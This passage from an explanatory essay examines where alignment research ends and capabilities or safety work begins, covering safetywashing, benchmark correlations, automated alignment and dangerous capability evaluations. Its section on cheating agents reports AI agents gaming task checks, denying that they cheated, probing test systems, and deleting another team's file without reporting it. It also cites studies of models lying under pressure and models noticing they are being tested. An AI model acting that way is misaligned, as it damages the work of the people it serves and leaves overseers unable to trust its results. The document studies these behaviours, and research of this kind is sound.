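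They also doubt that older methods will carry over to neural networks. Engineers can often fix an ordinary program by finding and correcting the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line. Developers test it case by case, which reveals little about the cases they didn't test. This is a reasonable objection to DeepMind's confidence in testing, though DeepMind's claim concerns only severe harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that a more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable. It proposes separate measures of whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, predicts when it is likely to fail, and fails without serious consequences.

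The argument about averages also excludes less reliability research than it appears to. It applies to calibration on ordinary questions, which is an average-case problem, but Ngo's grid puts research on adversarial inputs in the worst-case row.

Some robustness research bears directly on an AI's goals. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a model that exploits the errors of its reward model to an attacker looking for inputs that fool a classifier. Making a reward model harder to fool is therefore both robustness and alignment research, whereas making a car better at recognising stop signs, even if it saves more lives, is only robustness research.

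Publishing separate totals for each kind of work would address the counting problem without requiring anyone to give up the broad label, but readers who see only the headline figure would still be misled. Supporters of the broad view therefore have a good case that reliability work belongs to AI safety, but a poor case that all of it belongs to alignment.

### Bias and other present harms

The same disagreement divides AI safety from AI ethics, a field concerned with fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model marks women down because earlier recruiters did. Under the Codex test, the model is misaligned if the company wanted a fair ranking and the model could have produced one. If the company is content with the ranking, the model is aligned with its operator, even though it still marks women down.

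*AI Safety* (2024), a critique of the term, treats harm to disadvantaged groups as "a harm of misalignment", because the AI has not absorbed the public consensus on ethics. This use of "misalignment" judges an AI by the public's values rather than its operator's intentions, so an AI could be misaligned while doing exactly what its operator asked. The critique also warns that a focus on safety may draw attention away from less visible harms. For example, an applicant whom a model ranked unfairly may never find out, so nobody reports a failure.

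*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the difference between safety and ethics research as control versus justice. Safety researchers ask how to keep an AI to its objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represents. In a network of authors from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, about 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and just over half of those with at least two papers had a mixture of safety and ethics terms, so the camps are probably less distinct than the 83% suggests.

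Ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that demands for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to know what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call the first complaint the "Distraction Argument" and the second the "Scoping Argument".

The complaint about vagueness does not distinguish the two fields, because critics make a similar complaint about agent foundations, which is among the purest examples of alignment research. The complaint about distraction is harder to dismiss. People worried about extinction have a version of it too, fearing that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on those risks would only lose its automatic priority and would have to compete on how much harm it prevents.

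That would be fair if funders could judge the merits well. But only present harms have victims and data that funders can examine, so the comparison may be biased against preventing a future catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophic risk would have no more merit than other work. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely will disagree, and the two sides will then be arguing about the size of the risk rather than the definition.

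Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of safety leaves out some ethical questions, such as who may legitimately hold power through AI and what people are owed after an AI has harmed them, because these are not mainly about preventing harm. They still recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### Agents that cheat

Cheating by AI agents shows how both sides can claim the same behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests on AI models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios:

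| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that small differences in score may mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has some interest in what those developers think of it.

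In one scenario, agents had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. To the company that lost the file, this is a reliability problem, much like a fault in a backup program. Gray Swan describes the test as being about "ordinary tasks", but classifies the results under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. It lists bias among its "general risks". Its co-founder Zico Kolter described the aim in terms of alignment, saying people want to know "there is reasonable alignment in there by default".

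The reliability reading is most plausible where the agent misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three versions of the instructions. The strictest version, which told models not to cheat and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the cheating might therefore have come from unclear instructions, but the warning would also deter a model optimizing only for its score. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

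In other evidence, cheating looks more like a lasting inclination. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. On a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A random error would not carry over in this way. But the agents may have concluded from the accepted cheat that cheating was allowed, which would again be a misunderstanding.

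The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If the models knew they had cheated, their denials are hard to describe as a lack of ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, because the model passes a difficult test without doing the work. So even someone who only wants to measure capabilities has a reason to study cheating.

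The choice of label can also change how large the alignment problem looks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, partly from GitHub, where programmers report software bugs. A language model classified 43% of them as "other misalignment" and only 6% as "reward hacking". It rated the harm as negligible or minor in nearly four-fifths of cases. Nobody verified the reports, and a company could have recorded many of them as ordinary defects.

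Researchers' responses to cheating are easier to classify than the cheating itself. Under stricter instructions, the models in Kouremetis's study moved from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. Blocking web access makes the test more reliable. It is alignment research to study why the models then looked for another way to cheat and whether training can remove that tendency.

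## How can capabilities work presented as safety be detected?

When an improvement could be described as making a product either better or safer, a company can choose the description that sounds better. Critics call it safetywashing when a company misuses this choice to present capability improvements as progress in safety. Researchers have looked for it statistically by checking whether a safety test ranks models in the same order as tests of general ability. It is harder to check claims about whole strategies, such as the claim that safety researchers need to build frontier models (the most capable of their time).

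### Where the word comes from

The 2022 LessWrong post *Safetywashing* proposed the word, modelled on "greenwashing", for misleadingly portraying a project as friendlier to alignment than it is. It illustrated greenwashing with a butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain and many millions to advertise. Its example of safetywashing was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The writer had read only the company's website and called this judgement a guess. One commenter remembered hearing the word often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

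Safetywashing can involve work that makes a system safer, so finding some safety benefit does not refute an accusation of safetywashing. Greenwashing can also do some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse towels probably save water, even if the hotel mainly wants a smaller laundry bill.

Some critics apply a similar charge more widely. In an opinion piece for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and says that technical safety methods offer only "a safety veneer". On this view, nearly all the disputed work is a veneer, so the charge no longer helps to separate alignment research from capabilities research.

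### Deliberate relabelling and honest confusion

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which has the same title as the post, describes three reasons capabilities work gets labeled as safety. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching. Researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. And people tend to assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is safety research. The first two give someone a motive to mislead, but the third can happen unintentionally.

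The meaning of a word can also change. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. Someone who learned the word after this expansion may sincerely call work "safety" that an earlier researcher would have called quality control.

An outsider can rarely tell whether capabilities work was presented as safety by mistake or on purpose. For example, the bias test BBQ contains ambiguous questions, in which a prejudiced model may fall back on a stereotype, and "disambiguated" ones, in which the text states the answer. The disambiguated questions mostly test reading, and BBQ includes them for comparison. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on them as a safety measure. They call this a mistake, but the published scores would not show whether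 it was deliberate.

Accusations are also easier to make about safety than about the environment, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. Some researchers worry that "safetywashing" will become a way to attack anyone with a different theory. Ren and colleagues partly avoid this problem by leaving motives out of their definition. They say safetywashing occurs when people mistake a technique for safety research although it does not improve safety disproportionately compared with a system's other properties, and researchers can try to measure whether it does.

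### Scoring capability with a single number

Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed comparing the safety and capability gains of individual projects. In the 2024 paper, they and their colleagues examined whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring models.

The team first made a table, or matrix, $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each of several ordinary capability benchmarks. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because its scores happened to be more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find a set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the weighted total vary as much as possible between models. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) These weights are the first principal component, $PC_1$, and the weighted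 total for model $i$ is its capabilities score:

$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings have little to do with each other. If there are no ties, it equals

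$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models.

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −1.96 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 15 | −0.89 | 35 | 70 |
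| C | 50 | 35 | 0.20 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 0.58 | 45 | 65 |
| E | 65 | 60 | 2.07 | 60 | 45 |

With two positively correlated capability tests, both weights are always about 0.71. Model E is 1.22 standard deviations above the mean in knowledge and 1.70 above it in maths, so its capabilities score is 0.71 × (1.22 + 1.70), or about 2.07.

The models rank almost the same on truthfulness as on capability. Only B and C change places, so $\sum d_i^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resisting flattery, $\sum d_i^2$ is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A company that replaced model D with model E could announce that truthfulness had risen from 45 to 60, even if it had only trained a larger model. E does worse than D on the flattery test, so the company could not claim an improvement there.

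### Which safety tests tracked capability

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models and, separately, to 27 base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. They used 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and common sense. The main analysis included only models whose weights anyone could download, such as Llama-3 70B and Falcon 180B, and all of them are far behind the best models of 2026.

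The first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' capability scores, so one number summarised their general ability fairly well. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another test of ability. The team treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

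These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
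| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

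About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Many correlated just as highly with the computing power used in training, including MT-Bench (0.80) and TruthfulQA (0.83). The strong negative correlation for WMDP is unsurprising, because each correct answer about weapons lowered a model's score.

The name of a research area did not reliably predict how closely its tests tracked general capabilities. Researchers use the term "adversarial robustness" for both ANLI, an older test made of language questions that had fooled earlier models, and jailbreak tests. ANLI had a correlation of 0.82 with general capabilities, while jailbreak tests had low or negative correlations. For image models, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, but resistance to deliberately altered images had a correlation of −0.42.

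Even the choice of formula matters, because someone who compared models by Brier score could easily mistake a more knowledgeable model for one that better understood its own limits. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, and it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their RMS calibration error is zero. But in its simplest form, the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. Among chat models, Brier scores on one test had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for RMS calibration error.

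The paper's case against scalable oversight is weaker. Researchers in that field use GPQA and QuALITY because the answers are hard for people to check, and then study whether a less capable judge can reach the right answer with help. A model's own score on GPQA measures its capability but not how well the oversight worked. Ren and colleagues are more convincing when they complain that scalable oversight work often reports only better question-answering.

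### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came closest to repeating the analysis. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. Refusal of harmful requests was an exception. It correlated strongly with excessive refusal, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others. The main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

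They also returned to BBQ, where one question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that the text does not say. A sexist model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. This is a fairly clear case in which a general improvement in reasoning could look like progress against bias.

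But Desai and colleagues also found that tests can resemble one another because of how they are scored. Tests in which a language model graded free-form answers tended to be similar whatever they were supposed to measure. A safety test may therefore correlate with a capability test partly because both use multiple-choice questions.

Researchers can design tests that separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking each model about a fact twice, first under pressure to lie and then in neutral terms. A model lied if its answer under pressure contradicted its neutral answer, and was only mistaken if it gave the same wrong answer both times. Across 27 models, computing power had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. No model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases.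 *PropensityBench* (2025) takes a similar approach with agents, giving them a safe tool that always fails and a forbidden one so easy to use that an agent is unlikely to avoid it for lack of ability.

The newest results also suggest that some harms do not decrease as models become more capable. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses human-rights scenarios to score models on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models, but it was only slightly better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was more than a point lower.

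These comparisons cover only a few models, and small samples can mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. In their first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with academic knowledge, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16. They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models on R-Judge's headline score. So a benchmark can be a poor measure of safety even if it doesn't measure capability.

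### Can useful research produce a high correlation?

Research on a problem can be useful even when the correlation across models is high. In the invented example, suppose researchers train model C to admit when it does not know something. Its truthfulness score rises from 30 to 50, and its capability scores stay the same. The correlation between truthfulness and capability is still 0.9, although the training raised C's truthfulness score by more than the difference between D and E. Judging a training method therefore requires comparing the same model before and after training. Ren and colleagues accept that this comparison is possible but doubt that researchers will stick to it once a safety score becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easy way to raise the score.

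The result also depends on how developers trained the models. If training model E to resist flattery raises its score from 45 to 80, the correlation for that test changes from −0.3 to 0.5. A reader raised this problem in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the paper. More capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, so a high correlation may reflect successful safety research. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with a suitable mixture of safety training.

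One author agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection and might not persist in later models. He defended them as "a practical starting point" for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow. In the summary, the ideal training method is even one that would make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. A high correlation would be evidence that such a method had worked.

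A safety problem solved by scale is still solved, and Ren and colleagues do not deny this. Their main advice is about where to spend effort. If larger models will become more truthful anyway, they argue, safety researchers should work on something else. They draw on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that clever methods tend to lose to simpler ones that make good use of growing computing power. Ren and colleagues think their advice could matter especially if AI begins to speed up AI research, because safety teams might then have only a small share of the computing power and could waste it on making models smarter.

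This is sensible advice for a funder, but it relies on correlations to predict the effects of scale, and those correlations can reverse. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had absorbed more human misconceptions, so a researcher following this advice would have treated the problem as one that scale would not solve. Even larger models later did better. The summary acknowledges this reversal and predicts the same for sycophancy, which weakens the case for using today's negative correlation to predict which problems will last. The advice also does not help people harmed by a model before a better one replaces it.

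A high correlation may also mean that the benchmark misses the problem. MT-Bench has 80 conversational questions, and a good score on it is almost no evidence of whether a model would deceive its developers when it mattered. The correlation of 0.79 is a good reason not to advertise MT-Bench scores as safety progress, but it is much weaker support for the paper's broader conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm", because many theorists worry about failures that MT-Bench was not designed to find.

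### Do safety researchers need to build frontier models?

Correlations help little when a company openly does capabilities research and argues that safety requires it. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", and gave four reasons. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

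The essay lists "capabilities" separately from "alignment capabilities" (new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (testing whether those ways work), so this is not simple relabelling. It also counts RLHF as safety research, partly because later methods were built on it. The question is whether the need for safety research justifies the capabilities work.

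In notes titled *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it does not discuss incentives. He wrote that the company, its founders, its funders and its staff would "face enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a promise to resist them would need a long justification. He also asked how Anthropic's actions would affect other AI companies, and why those companies would pay attention to its safety work.

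The essay acknowledges part of the problem, describing a "difficult trade-off" between speeding up dangerous technology and leaving cautious researchers to study systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it, but began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is some evidence of restraint, but it does not answer Matuschak's point about incentives, since the pressure to release grows as a company raises more money and faces more competition.

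The four reasons make a fairly strong case for access to frontier models. Christiano's experience supports the second, since most of the methods he hoped would follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3. But researchers do not always need to build a model to get access to one. Wang and four other independent researchers tested 22 models through the developers' ordinary online services. The tests for reward-seeking in o3 needed more access, because they used versions saved at different points in training, which only OpenAI could provide. But a company could give outside researchers such access, so even this example does not show that every safety-minded group needs to train its own frontier model.

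Researchers could test Anthropic's argument by trying to reproduce its main safety findings on models a generation older. If most of the findings hold, the newest models were less necessary than the company supposed. Researchers could also examine whether safety results have delayed or changed particular releases. If a company would have built the same models on the same schedule without its safety researchers, their work may still be valuable, but it cannot be the reason for building the models.

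### The argument from automated alignment research

A similar argument applies to AI systems that do research. In 2023 OpenAI proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it with vast amounts of computing power. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives the main argument for this kind of plan, which is that safety will fall behind if huge numbers of AIs are improving capabilities while only people work on safety. The argument is strongest if the AIs will be doing capabilities research anyway.

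Critics reply that the same assistants can do both kinds of work. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* warns of a high risk that they will do more for capabilities. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* adds that a human-level automated researcher would itself be a form of AGI and pose similar risks, so the plan works only if this researcher is easier to align than AGI in general. Some critics also see the plan as a convenient excuse, because a company can say it must hurry towards AGI to build the system that will protect people from AGI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, had argued that alignment and capabilities research are not always opposed. Even if so, that does not show which of them a particular assistant would help more.

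A second criticism concerns the quality of the alignment research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automation could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers cannot directly measure the alignment of a very advanced AI, so they rely on substitutes such as test scores. Automated research might produce far more evidence than people could check, with the same hidden error in much of it. Some of the arguments might be beyond human understanding.

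In August 2026 Anthropic published a partial reply. It built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known alignment failure to fix, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained another model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried again many times to improve the results on safety benchmarks. Anthropic argued that this was comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), starting the agents with ideas written by people did not improve their results.

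This experiment avoids the usual kind of safetywashing fairly well. Each agent worked on a given model and could not use methods that copied behaviour from a stronger one, so a better score did not simply reflect the use of a more capable model. But the reply covers only failures that people understand well enough to write a benchmark for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is mostly about failures that have no trustworthy benchmark, where a system that is very good at raising scores might make matters worse.

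*Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes judging research directly from judging the process that produced it. It notes that automating other fields, including capabilities research, would raise some of the same difficulties. Developers could therefore help show whether an agent helps alignment more than capabilities by giving it problems of both kinds that human experts find similarly hard, and publishing its results on both. They could also plant subtle errors in alignment studies, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT, and measure how many the reviewers catch. If the agent were much better at capabilities research, or if reviewers missed most of the errors, the promise of automated alignment would be a poor reason to build the agent sooner.

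## Do evaluations of dangerous capabilities count as alignment research?

AI companies test whether their models could automate much of AI research, because progress might then become too fast for people to oversee. They also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Safety teams and nonprofits run many of these dangerous capability evaluations, which is one reason people call them alignment research. But a good measurement of a model's abilities also helps anyone trying to increase them.

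### From a threat to a threshold

In "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023), Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to. They advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. A capability evaluation therefore shows what a model could do if it were misaligned, without measuring whether it is.

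The following year Mary Phuong and colleagues, also at DeepMind, applied the idea in "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities". They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, spreading copies of themselves, and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities, a result that developers of the best models can no longer report.

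Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, is an example of current practice. (A system card describes the tests that a company ran on a model before releasing it.) The evaluators began with two threats. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones.

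Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a task that resembles the threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one approach in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The score is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% with it. If each group has 20 people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 44 percentage points, so the model may have been useless or a great help. With 200 people in each group, the interval runs from about 12 to 28. Large trials are slow and expensive, so companies often have to make decisions using weaker evidence. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because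 their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

A model that refuses to do a task may still be able to do it. Evaluators therefore try to draw out its full ability, a practice called elicitation. To test whether Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. This variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

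Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold it chose in advance. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, partly because the model shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to other recent models.

### What the same model is inclined to do

Anthropic also tested how Opus 5.5 responded to cybersecurity requests, this time leaving its safety training in place to see how the model would behave. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Refusals interfere with a capability evaluation because they can hide what a model is able to do, but in this test they were part of what was measured. Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat is a similar alignment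 evaluation.

Anthropic also runs an automated audit of each new model's behaviour. As the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores various internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the state is connected to a particular choice the model made. One of these states, treating the situation as a test, scored at least 6 in 36% of the transcripts from Opus 5.5 and 43% of those from Mythos 5.2. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes what the models do. Without such an estimate, outsiders cannot tell how far good behaviour in the audit would continue in ordinary use.

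The two kinds of evaluation can lead a company to change one risk judgement without changing the other. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the risk from automated AI research stayed at "low", while the risk of catastrophe from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. So tests of ability can produce evidence about alignment by accident, if the model does something alarming during them.

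### The case against counting them

Christiano's definition gives a reason to leave these evaluations out, because testing whether an AI knows how to make a weapon doesn't show what the AI is trying to do.

The evaluations also don't change the model. Developers usually respond to a worrying result by restricting access or adding filters. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two forms of Anthropic's latest top model share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

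This second reason is weaker than it looks, because plenty of alignment research changes no model. Højmark and colleagues, for example, set out only to measure reward-seeking. Their work differs from a dangerous-capability evaluation because it measures a model's motives rather than its abilities. Knowing a car's top speed helps a regulator judge how dangerous the car is, but few people would call measuring it research on brakes.

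A more practical worry is that the evaluations help developers build the systems that evaluators fear. To improve a model, a developer needs hard problems with reliable answers, which evaluators produce. If a program can grade the answers, the developer can use the same problems for reinforcement learning. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, acknowledged this overlap in a note (METR 2026). Companies train so heavily on gradable tasks, the researcher wrote, that an evaluator who wants tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities essentially has to build more realistic training settings than the companies have.

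Elicitation also overlaps with product development. To find the limits of an agent's ability, an evaluator may build a better "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job. Start-ups that sell agents need better harnesses too.

### Who owned FrontierMath?

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch AI's associate director apologised.

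Besides providing money, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3's score. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly, but did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Many contributors never learned this.

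Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Critics answered that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. A developer that can run the test at any time can use it on many small models and keep the changes that raise the score. An outside group that tests only finished models gives the developer much less help. Some contributors had probably also thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI.

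Others doubted that the harm was large, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems, and thought that showing the public how fast AI was improving was worth some acceleration. It is unclear how much FrontierMath helped OpenAI. FrontierMath also tests mathematics, which isn't dangerous in itself, so the case is only indirect evidence about tests of AI's ability to help with weapons or hacking. It shows that the same problems can serve as a warning or as a development tool, depending on who holds the answers and how often they can run the test.

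### A curve for investors

METR's "time horizon" has attracted a different complaint. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in RLHF. $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

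METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. If $\beta$ is 0.7, a model with that horizon would complete a one-hour task 83% of the time. It would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 1 hour 13 minutes, and at least 98% of the time on tasks of up to about 6 minutes. The 6-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR has too few tasks to check that end of the curve.

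METR measures time horizons partly to help people forecast dangerous abilities, but investors have also used the trend. *2026*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calls the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extends METR's trend to predict that agents will reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

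METR's researcher warned against taking a 50% horizon of a day to mean that anyone can delegate a day's work, since some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The researcher also called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because METR's tasks are self-contained while long human projects usually involve other people. But horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, doubling every three and a half months rather than the seven Sequoia had assumed. Sequoia's dates may therefore be too late for the horizon, even if they are too optimistic about reliability.

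*How to game the METR plot* adds that METR draws its tasks from areas where developers are trying to improve. It also shows that a model's overall accuracy, the task lengths and an assumed value of $\beta$ are enough to recover roughly the same trend. METR's researcher has described the horizon as a way to turn a benchmark score into something intuitive, and so might accept much of this. The measure is useful to policymakers because it is intuitive, which is probably also why investors quote it.

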